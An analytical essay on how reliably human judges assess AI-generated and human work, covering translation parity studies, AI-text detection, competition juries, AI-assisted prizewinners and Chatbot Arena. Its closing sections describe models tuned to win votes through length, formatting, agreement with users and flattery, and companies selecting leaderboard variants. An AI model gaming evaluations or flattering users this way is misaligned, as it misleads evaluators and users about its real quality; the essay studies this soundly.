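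In one set of 135 pairs, the five judges were unanimous on 81 and split four to one on 33, so 84% of pairs had a clear favourite. Guessing would have produced a majority that large in only 37.5% of pairs. The researchers had deliberately damaged some scripts, for example by making the dialogue less natural, and most of the panel confirmed the loss of quality in 27 of 30 cases. Only two of the judges had professional experience of drama, so a panel doesn't have to consist entirely of experts to notice such damage.

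Agreement alone still doesn't show whether judges have found a fault or share a taste. Pointing out the supposed fault and asking them to vote again would reveal more. A reader who had missed a contradiction in the plot should change their mind. Someone who likes the explanatory sentences in the Ernaux imitation may understand the experts' objection and still prefer that version. Chakrabarty and Dhillon could run this test by showing lay readers the experts' written reasons, which they already have. Translation researchers have tried something similar.

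### What happened in translation

A translation has to match its source, so anyone who knows both languages can check a disputed word. This makes translation a better test of expertise than fiction.

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" with professional translators. Their evidence was that bilingual crowd workers' ratings of the system and of a professional translation did not differ significantly, which doesn't prove that the two were equal.

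The workers had also judged each sentence separately, so they could miss errors that only show up across sentences, such as a company being given one name in the first sentence and another in the third. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the human and machine versions both as single sentences and as whole documents. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents. Since professionals made both sets of judgments, this part of the reversal came from how much text the judges saw rather than from their expertise.

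*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also criticizes the choice of judges in the 2018 test. The studies supporting the use of crowd workers were done when machine translation was worse, and crowd workers who could spot the blunders of those older systems might miss the subtler errors of a newer one.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators ranked systems in a substantially different order from the crowd and clearly preferred human translation. A later experiment suggests one reason. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from a reference translation, and to favour literal machine output. Good translators often depart from the literal wording on purpose, and crowd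 workers who can't read the source can't easily tell a skilful departure from a mistake. The design of the test therefore probably accounts for some of their errors. WMT, the main annual contest in machine translation, now has professional translators compare each entry with its source.

### Where translation stands now

Human translators have since lost their lead in some of these professional evaluations. In one part of WMT, annotators mark individual errors in machine translations and in a human reference. According to *REBEAL* (2026), the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In the 2024 contests, the references ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth.

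The 2021 finding that professionals clearly prefer human translation no longer holds in general. But these rankings don't mean that machines now outperform the best translators, because each reference is one particular translation that the organisers obtained, and some were poor. Annotators found at least one error in 18.6% to 86.7% of the reference's segments, depending on the language pair.

The best translations have also become hard to tell apart. *In the Blind* (2026) looked at the highest-rated translation of each of 1,409 paragraphs from the 2025 contest. Human judges had scored these translations between 83 and 99 out of 100, the range where automatic measures are worst at separating good translations from better ones. The organisers still base the official ranking on human judgments, which *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues,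 2025) describes as more reliable than automatic scores. Many researchers don't use human judges. *Pearmut* (2026) classified 108 translation papers from three major conferences in 2025. Human evaluation would have been appropriate in 81, but only 26 included any.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) instead collects passages that current systems mistranslate. In one English example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for women. Each contributor supplied a correct translation and wrote rules to catch the likely mistake, in this case that the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman. The collection has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. On 911 of them, the best of 29 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules about 40% of the time. Contributors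 could submit a passage only if nearly all the systems on the site failed it, so that figure doesn't measure performance on ordinary text.

The researchers then asked 22 people, all fluent in the relevant languages, to score translations of 317 examples before and after reading the rules. The average score for the human translations rose from 81.4 to 90.8 out of 100, while Gemini's fell from 77.0 to 68.1, so the gap grew from 4.4 points to 22.7.

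Pointing out an error changed the judges' scores more than it should have if they had merely preferred a different style. They had probably missed many of the errors, or noticed them without seeing that they mattered, even though they were fluent in both languages. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that judges lacked information rather than simply having different tastes.

Some of the change may be due to suggestion, since a judge who reads an official-looking rule may defer to it. The contributors who wrote the rules had also written the human translations, so the rules favoured those translations. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that judges and contributors may have differed about how much a problem mattered. Adding a few rules about harmless features would show how far judges mark a translation down just to follow a rule.

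### Who can recognise AI text?

Blind judging works only if the judges can't guess who wrote what, and most people can't. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), by Clark and colleagues, found that untrained judges couldn't reliably distinguish human from machine text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found the same for news articles. Readers rated how likely each article was to come from a machine, and they gave human and AI articles almost the same ratings. They didn't reliably detect articles from any of the six models, including small ones that anyone can download.

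Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to help people much in recognizing AI-written text about it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which academic reviewers did no better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI had written abstracts in their own field.

Frequent use of AI for writing seems to make people better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave freelancers 60 articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o. Four people who never used AI for writing identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. They still rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5. Five people who often used AI for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Across five rounds and 300 articles,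 the majority vote of these five was wrong only once, although they received no training or feedback.

The two groups looked for different signs. The non-users took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, although the reverse is true. The frequent users knew which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

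The study had only five skilled judges, so it can't show how common the skill is. The researchers found one person who was nearly perfect and then recruited four more with a similar background. But the study helps explain why larger panels seem to lack the skill. If 5% of a panel were right 94% of the time and everyone else guessed, the panel would be right about 52% of the time, which is easy to mistake for chance.

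Judges who recognise AI text may let that influence their verdict on its quality. The graders of GDPval could sometimes guess which model had produced a response from its punctuation. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked their excerpts with Pangram, a program that detects AI text. The more strongly Pangram identified a prompted excerpt as AI, the less the experts liked it, and this pattern was much weaker among the public. Three measures of style, including the density of clichés, accounted for about a quarter of the link among experts.

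The rest could reflect other faults that those measures miss, or the experts may have recognised AI writing and marked it down for that reason. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged 3% of the AI excerpts instead of 97%, and the experts' dislike disappeared. Either explanation fits this result, because fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the clues that AI had written the text. Asking the experts to judge human passages full of clichés would help to separate the two. If they disliked those just as much, prejudice against AI could not be the reason.

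### How long does the skill last?

OpenAI released a new kind of model, o1, during Russell and colleagues' experiments, so they tested the same five judges on its most capable version, o1-Pro. Four still caught at least 90% of the AI articles. The fifth, who had caught between 87% and 100% in the earlier rounds, caught 17%, and then none in the last round, where the researchers had told the model to make its articles sound more human. This judge had relied too heavily on informal language as a sign of a human author, and o1-Pro could write informally.

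Switching to another company's model could also make detection less accurate. Another judge, who had never used Claude, identified 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, and mislabeled 30% of the human articles in the Claude round as AI-written. This judge relied more than the others on a list of words typical of AI, and Claude overuses different words.

The majority verdict stayed accurate despite both failures because the five judges looked for different things. It was wrong about one of the 30 articles by o1-Pro and none of the 30 humanised ones. A panel whose members use different methods is therefore likely to stay accurate longer than any one of them, unless a new model removes several kinds of clue at once. Fine-tuning a model on an author's books may do that, since some of the experts who preferred the results had thought they could recognise AI writing.

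All the models in these experiments date from 2024 and have had several successors. To find out how quickly the skill fades, researchers could test the same judges every year on articles from the newest models, with some of the original 300 articles as a fixed comparison. If the judges began to misjudge the old articles too, the judges themselves would have changed, perhaps because they had read so much AI writing that it no longer sounded odd.

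## What have art and writing competitions shown?

When a work made with AI wins a prize, the jury's reliability partly determines what the win shows, though journalists often treat it as a sign of how good AI has become. Researchers had studied wine and music juries long before anyone entered AI work in a contest.

### How consistent are juries without AI?

An arts jury normally judges each entry once, so nobody learns whether it would reach the same verdict twice. Wine competitions are easier to check because the organisers can serve the same wine again without telling the judges. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports tests of between 65 and 70 expert judges a year in California from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, with triplicate samples from the same bottle hidden among them.

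About one judge in ten placed repeated samples of the same wine within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes rated the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so their ratings were less reliable for the wines that win medals.

In a second study, published in 2009, Hodgson compared the results of 13 American wine competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of those winners received no award at all in another competition. Luck can easily produce such mixed results. A wine with a one-in-ten chance of gold at each competition has a 41% chance of winning at least one gold in five competitions.

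These wine-tasting figures don't transfer directly to fiction or painting. Tasters get tired, and many of the wines may have been close in quality. The same experiment would be hard to run on a literary jury, because a judge who read the same story three times would notice.

The Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels offers a different kind of check. Twelve finalists play over six evenings, two each evening, in an order that the organisers draw by lot before the first round. Since the draw has nothing to do with talent, the evening on which a pianist plays should not affect the result. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, give the results of the eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991:

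| Final rank | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 5–8 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9–12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Half of the pianists who played on the fifth evening finished in the top four, compared with 18% of those who played on the first. The last three evenings produced 28 of the 44 top-four places. By a rough calculation, a split at least that uneven between the two halves of the week would arise by chance about one time in twenty. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996), the original analysis, used fuller tests and found that the day had a statistically significant effect, much stronger for pianists than for violinists. Ginsburgh and Weyers also cite *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001), which found that the second pianist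 of an evening had better odds than the first.

The marking system may be partly to blame. Jurors enter their grades each evening and can't revise them after hearing the other finalists. A juror who hears a superb performance on the first evening may hold back the top marks in case somebody plays better later in the week.

The table shows that luck moved some pianists up or down, but it doesn't support Ginsburgh and Weyers's conclusion that the finalists seem to be "randomly ranked". A juror could be influenced by the order of performance and still hear real differences. The twelve finalists had survived earlier rounds that began with about 85 pianists. Luck probably matters most among finalists because they are already close in ability.

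Highly ranked pianists have more success later, either because they play better or because a high rank brings them work. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the randomly drawn playing order to separate these explanations. Pianists with a lucky draw should be no more talented on average than those with an unlucky one, so if they have better careers, the likely cause is their higher rank. An earlier version of the study, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?*, reports that high scores do affect later success. The method assumes that the draw affects careers only through the ranking, which would be false if, say, concert promoters mostly attended the later evenings. If the assumption holds, a winner's later success is poor evidence that the jury chose well, because the prize helped to cause it.

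### Cases in which AI use is established

Jason Allen won first place at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture he entered as the work of "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The two judges didn't know that Midjourney was an AI program, but both later said they would have given the picture first place anyway. Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had used at least 624 prompts to produce the image, which he then retouched with other software. He competed in a category for emerging artists, so the win doesn't show that the picture could have beaten professional work.

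In 2023 the German photographer Boris Eldagsen won the creative category of the open competition at the Sony World Photography Awards with a black-and-white picture of two women. He refused the prize, saying that he had made the picture with AI and had entered it to find out whether competitions were ready for such images. The organisers replied that he had told them about the AI before they announced the winners, and that they had considered the picture eligible.

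A year later, Miles Astray did the opposite and entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of another competition, the 1839 Awards. The photograph took third place with the jury and won the public vote before the organisers disqualified it.

A science-fiction contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu came closest to an experiment. In 2023 its organiser invited Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, to enter a story made with AI, as Fu Changyi of the organising association confirmed in Yangtse Evening Post's *五十多篇AI辅助创作的科幻小说获奖了，它们是这样被评选出来的* (2026). The organiser hid the AI's role from the judges, according to Yu in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, an online list of prizes for works that involved AI. In 66 rounds of prompting, the AI produced the title, prose, illustrations and author's pen name, which took three hours according to AI Business' *Author Admits to Using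 AI to Write Award-winning Novel*.

The story won second prize. Yu notes that 18 of the roughly 200 entries shared that prize and that 90 received an award of some kind. The judges, who didn't know that an AI had written the story, found it good enough for a prize that went to nearly one entry in ten, but they didn't rank it second overall.

The Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for short science fiction, is far more selective. It has accepted entries from non-humans since it began in 2013. Nikkei, the newspaper company that runs the award, announced the results of the 13th edition in *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026). The award received 2,107 entries, 450 more than the year before. The organisers counted 491 as partly the work of AI, up from 93, so AI-assisted stories account for nearly 90% of the growth. Writers had used AI in three of the four winning stories in the general division,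 including the grand prize winner.

If 23% of the entries in the general division had involved AI and the four winners had been drawn at random, the chance that three or more were AI-assisted would be about 4%. But the 491 entries cover the whole competition, including its junior division. If children used AI less than adults did, the share in the general division was higher. If that share was one third, the chance rises to 11%. Writers who use AI may also differ from the rest in experience or ambition, so even if they clearly won more often than chance would predict, that wouldn't show that AI had improved their stories.

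The organisers' count also combines very different uses of AI. Shamizui, who won the grand prize for *Genome Tower*, reportedly used AI only to name a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi, another of the three, started from text written by ChatGPT, then corrected its muddled pronouns and broken logic, changed the ending and added scientific detail. En Shijima, the third, said that working with AI felt more like choosing than writing. Because the category includes all three, it provides little evidence of how well AI can write a novel.

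Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, caused similar confusion. Kudan first estimated that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, and headlines repeated the figure. She later said she had used ChatGPT for about one page of the 143, in an AI character's replies.

In 2025 a web novel won both the jury's grand prize and the readers' prize at a fantasy contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. According to Yu, its author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of the text. Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports that AlphaPolis then banned such works and cancelled its plans for a printed edition and a manga. The win is better evidence than the Hoshi results that largely machine-written fiction can please a jury and the public, at least in a popular genre with familiar conventions.

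### Two disputes over authorship

In 2026 the organisers of two international prizes investigated winning stories that detection software had flagged as AI-generated. Both authors denied using AI. The organisers examined the authors' drafts, found no evidence that AI had written the stories and upheld the awards, so neither story is an example of AI winning a prize.

Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize in May with "The Serpent in the Grove". *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone then ran every winning story since 2012 through the detector Pangram, which classified Nazir's story and two by other writers as involving at least "some" AI. The Commonwealth Foundation reviewed all the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that none had used AI to create their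 stories. On 1 July it named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries. Nazir said he wrote six or seven drafts, often by dictating into a phone (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). The magazine *Granta* had meanwhile ended its long partnership with the prize.

In October, Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". *The Atlantic* then reported that the AI-detection tool Pangram had flagged the whole story except for a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. He also rejected the suggestion that its difference from his earlier work was suspicious, arguing in ABC News' *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026) that writers can change and improve over five years.

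The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the files. The Caine Prize's *Press* page describes four draft documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and in November the trustees declared the matter closed. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that Kundizeza was relieved but thought the inquiry unnecessary.

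The Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine Prize both declined to rely on AI detectors. The foundation's director general, Razmi Farooq, said that detectors give inconsistent results, and the prize's trustees said that such tools alone are not a reliable basis for deciding who wrote something. A detector estimates how closely a text resembles machine writing. Drafts are more direct evidence of authorship because they show how a story developed.

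Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the stories it flags when most writers are honest. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 2,000 stories, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. It will flag 95 AI stories and 19 human ones, so one in six flagged stories will be human-written. If the false-alarm rate is 5% for writers whose English differs from most of the samples the detector's makers tested, and AI wrote the same share of that group's stories, half of the group's flagged stories will be human-written.

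Kejera argues that detectors are biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. The best-known evidence is a 2023 Stanford study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by foreign learners as AI-generated, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The study didn't test Pangram, whose makers report very few false alarms. But published fiction by African and Caribbean writers is unlike either set of essays, so neither the study nor Pangram's reported rate shows how often a detector would wrongly flag it.

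NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that every writer who faced such accusations in the year's prize scandals was nonwhite. That alone can't show whether the software is biased, because the Caine Prize is only for African writing. Bias could also come from the people who decide which prizes to check. A fairer test would run the same detector on the winning entries of many kinds of prizes, including stories from before 2022, for which a flag would almost certainly be a false alarm.

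### What can a win show?

A win shows that one jury, on one occasion, preferred a work to the other entries. To judge how good a system is, researchers would also need to know how many attempts the work took, how much a person changed it and how many similar entries lost.

Kamome Ashizawa, who won a Hoshi prize in 2022, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story, with a little help from AI, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. Someone who heard only that an AI-assisted story had won could easily misunderstand what the software did.

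Choosing among many outputs can make a system look much better than it usually is. If the quality of a system's stories follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the person choosing judges quality imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.5 between their opinion and true quality, the story they pick will on average be only about 1.25 standard deviations better. A prize for that story partly rewards the person's taste and patience, as it might for a photographer who takes hundreds of pictures and exhibits one.

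Over Allen's 624 prompts and Shen's 66 rounds, each man could use the results to guide his next instruction as well as choose the best one, which makes it even harder to divide the credit. A useful comparison would have several people work with the same system under a fixed limit on time and attempts, then enter a random sample of their results alongside their favourites. If only the favourites did well, selection would explain most of the success.

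Yu describes more than twenty prizewinning works that involved AI or were suspected of involving it. News reports and lists like this one leave out the AI-assisted entries that lost, so they can't show how often such entries win. Few organisers know how many of their losing entries used AI. Hoshi's organisers counted the AI-assisted entries, but without a breakdown by division and type of use, the count can't show whether the machine-written stories did better or worse than the rest.

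The number of entries a person submits also affects their chance of winning. Over its first 13 editions, the Hoshi award gave prizes to 152 of 29,587 entries, or about one in 195. If luck alone decided the outcome, a person with 100 entries would have about a 40% chance of winning at least once. Weak stories have worse odds, but AI makes it easy to produce many entries, and the less consistent the judges are, the more a person gains by submitting them all. The Hoshi rules for the 13th edition allowed only one entry per person.

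### What does the label "made by AI" do to a verdict?

In labeling experiments, researchers show different people the same work and vary only what they say about its origin. In 16 such experiments with about 27,000 participants, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that people rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average when told that AI had produced it. On a scale from 1 to 7, that would turn a 5 into a 4.7. The researchers tried to reduce the penalty in several ways, such as describing the AI in more human terms, but had little success.

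In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin (2025) asked 556 people to choose between passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and GPT-4's versions of them. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. Labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the version labelled human (Cohen's h of 0.28, by convention a small effect). Among thirteen AI models that judged the same passages, the shift was 34.3 points. People also praised features in texts labelled human that they criticised in texts labelled AI.

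The penalty for an AI label seems to depend on which quality people are rating. In experiments by Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), AI generated all the paintings, but half were labelled as human-made. Participants rated those paintings higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth, and the gap was larger for profundity and worth. Literary and art juries tend to value profundity, so the label may influence them more than it would someone choosing a picture for their home.

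Effects of this size are too small to change the result for a bad or outstanding entry, but they could easily decide the order of a close shortlist. A larger jury wouldn't cancel out the bias, because the label shifts most judges' scores in the same direction. However, most participants in these experiments were members of the public, and nobody has shown that experienced jurors mark entries down by the same amount.

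### Can juries judge blind, and should they?

Fiction is easier to anonymise than a piano recital. According to Nikkei's rules for the Hoshi award, the organisers withhold entrants' personal details from the judges. This would be harder for the Caine Prize, because "The Blue Fighter" had already appeared in a magazine under its author's name, and a judge can look up a published story in seconds.

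Even when entries are anonymous, judges may still think they recognise AI from the style, although most readers can't do so reliably. The novelist Ran Satomi, who judges a prize for young writers at Kanazawa University, admits in *小説部門：講評* (2025) that a jury can't detect every undeclared AI entry or other form of cheating, and chooses to assume good faith. This has a practical advantage as well as a moral one because, if the label experiments are a guide, a human writer whose story merely sounds like AI will lose marks when judges start looking for AI.

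Whether the judges should know about AI use depends on what the prize is for. If it rewards the best text, the origin is irrelevant and a label can only distort the result, but if it rewards a person's achievement, who wrote the story matters. Readers may also value a story as an account of its author's own experience, in which case it would be reasonable for them to value it differently after learning that a machine had invented it.

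An organiser can still judge the quality of entries separately from how they were made. The jury could rank anonymous entries for quality, and other people could then use drafts and interviews to check how the shortlisted writers had worked. The jury would then rank the entries without being told whether AI was used, and only a few entries would need to be investigated. The organiser would ask every finalist for the same evidence, so nobody would have to defend their work because a detector or a stranger had singled it out.

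The Caine Prize will move partly in this direction from 2027. It will require an AI declaration with every story a publisher submits and another from every shortlisted writer, and it will publish a procedure for handling concerns. But it will also give judges guidance on assessing possible AI use, so they will still consider a story's origin while judging its quality.

Other organisers have created separate competitions for work made with AI. The Jiangsu association added an AI section in 2026, open only to adults. It received just over 100 valid entries and gave prizes to 53. Entrants had to report how they had used AI, and compliance with the AI rules counted for 10 points. The Yangtse Evening Post reports that the judges gave no credit for skill with AI tools and rejected hollow, formulaic stories that they strongly suspected were written entirely by AI. The winner, She Xinyu, devised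 her story's plot and characters without AI, then used it to sift ideas for the setting and check for contradictions. The jury knew that AI had helped with every entry, so its verdicts show only how those entries compare with each other, not with human writing.

In France, three technology entrepreneurs have announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction written with AI. It had no jury or prize money at launch, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026).

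The volume of entries may change juries more than any of these rules. Japan's Hayakawa science-fiction contest usually receives about 400 entries but received 1,012 in 2026 (Kim, 2026, *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져"⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'*). Someone at the publisher guessed that at least two or three in ten involved generative AI, though nobody can confirm it. Three other Japanese contests grew by between 30% and 60%, and the extra reading could cost organisers millions of yen a year. The Hoshi award will close after its 14th edition, but the organisers don't blame AI in their notice and say the award has fulfilled its original role to a certain extent (Nikkei, 2026, *トピックス*).

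In most of these contests, critics, editors and newer writers reject nearly all the entries before the well-known final judges read any. If organisers can't afford more of these first readers, each will have to read faster. They would then be more likely to reject good stories, which the final judges would never see.

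## Can a system be tuned to win votes without doing better work?

Judges who have to read quickly rely partly on signs of good work. Students who understand a subject usually have more to say about it, so an examiner with a large pile of essays can grade many of them correctly by noticing which are long, tidy and confident. Length stops being a useful sign once students learn that it earns marks.

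A system trained on judges' verdicts can win more votes without doing better work. People vote for correct answers, but they also vote for length, neat layout, a confident tone and agreement with their own views. If tidier layout raises the predicted vote as much as a gain in accuracy does, and is easier to learn, training will mostly produce tidier layout. The system then wins more votes, but no one can tell from the votes alone how much of the gain comes from better work.

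In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that people in one of Anthropic's preference datasets tended to favour responses that matched the user's beliefs.

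Flattery may also win votes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which a person or a language model tried to talk someone into a wrong answer. The odds of success were 1.83 times as high when the persuader used flattery, after adjustment for other tactics. This is only an association, since people who were easy to persuade may also have attracted more flattery.

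### How much of a vote is style?

In August 2024 many users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena while the Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) answers by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log(P / (1 − P)) = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × z

P is the chance that A wins, and z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's:

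z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled

Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. A computer then estimates the strengths and γ together. If long answers win more often than their models' strengths can explain, γ is positive, and models that write long answers lose some of their rating. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

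LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each kind of formatting. If LMSYS rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of 43 rating points, which would turn an even match into a 56% chance of winning. Formatting looks more important when the formula leaves out length, probably because long answers also contain more lists and headings.

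The correction moved some models a long way. Several share a rank because LMSYS counts close models as tied.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

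On hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

This method can correct too much. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The formula may attribute the extra votes to length and lower the model's score for a real strength. The method can also correct too little, because it adjusts only for features that someone has measured. After newer models became more emotionally expressive, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added terms for emojis and for how positive an answer sounds. Arena acknowledges that this adjustment has the same weakness, since a positive tone may go with better answers. Giving voters the same content at different lengths would isolate the effect of length, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

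### Picking the best of many attempts

A company can also gain points without any training, by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the highest-scoring one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

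Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,400. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, each copy's rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so some copies score too high and others too low. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle. The luckiest copy will therefore score about 1,417, and the company has gained 17 points without improving anything. In general:

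expected gain = c × 347 / √(votes per copy)

The multiplier c is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

If the published copy receives another 2,000 votes and the ranking pools them with the first 1,000, the average excess falls from 17 points to about 6. If the ranking uses only the new votes, it disappears.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B on the live Arena site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that could choose which score to publish could still have gained four places without improving its model.

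The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 from testing twenty in another. These figures are inconsistent, because testing more versions can only raise the expected best score. Arena objected that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, so Arena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck alone. Even a gain of that size could matter at the top of the ranking, where neighbouring models are often only two or three points apart.

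In practice, companies enter versions that differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that choosing a truly better version is not a distortion, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 1,000 votes. On average, the top scorer will be 35 points above the group's mean. About 27 of those points are a real difference in rating, and the other 8 are luck that fresh votes will remove.

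But "real" here means only that voters prefer that version. If the versions differ mainly in length and cheerfulness, the company has picked the longest and most cheerful one. Choosing versions by their votes is a slow way of training on votes, and it has the same weakness.

Arena first answered the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since a company can use the private scores to decide what to release. Arena later said that its rules had allowed private testing since March 2024 and were open to every developer. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

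Private testing gives companies data as well as scores, because each battle sends them a visitor's request. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Old requests are useful for preparing a model because visitors submit many of them again. Of the requests that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January.

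Singh and colleagues tested how much this data could help by training a small model on three mixtures, with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The researchers read these results as a sign that the training had fitted the model to the leaderboard instead of improving it in general.

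Arena pointed out that GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the experiment includes no human votes. A model that practises on the kinds of questions people ask should also get better at answering them, and that improvement wouldn't show up on an exam about facts. The experiment shows that Arena data raises scores on Arena-like questions, but it can't show how much of the rise comes from style.

### Llama 4 Maverick

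Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a new family of models on 5 April. It reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Meta released a different version for download.

When users noticed, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from developers, and it changed the rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the original rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

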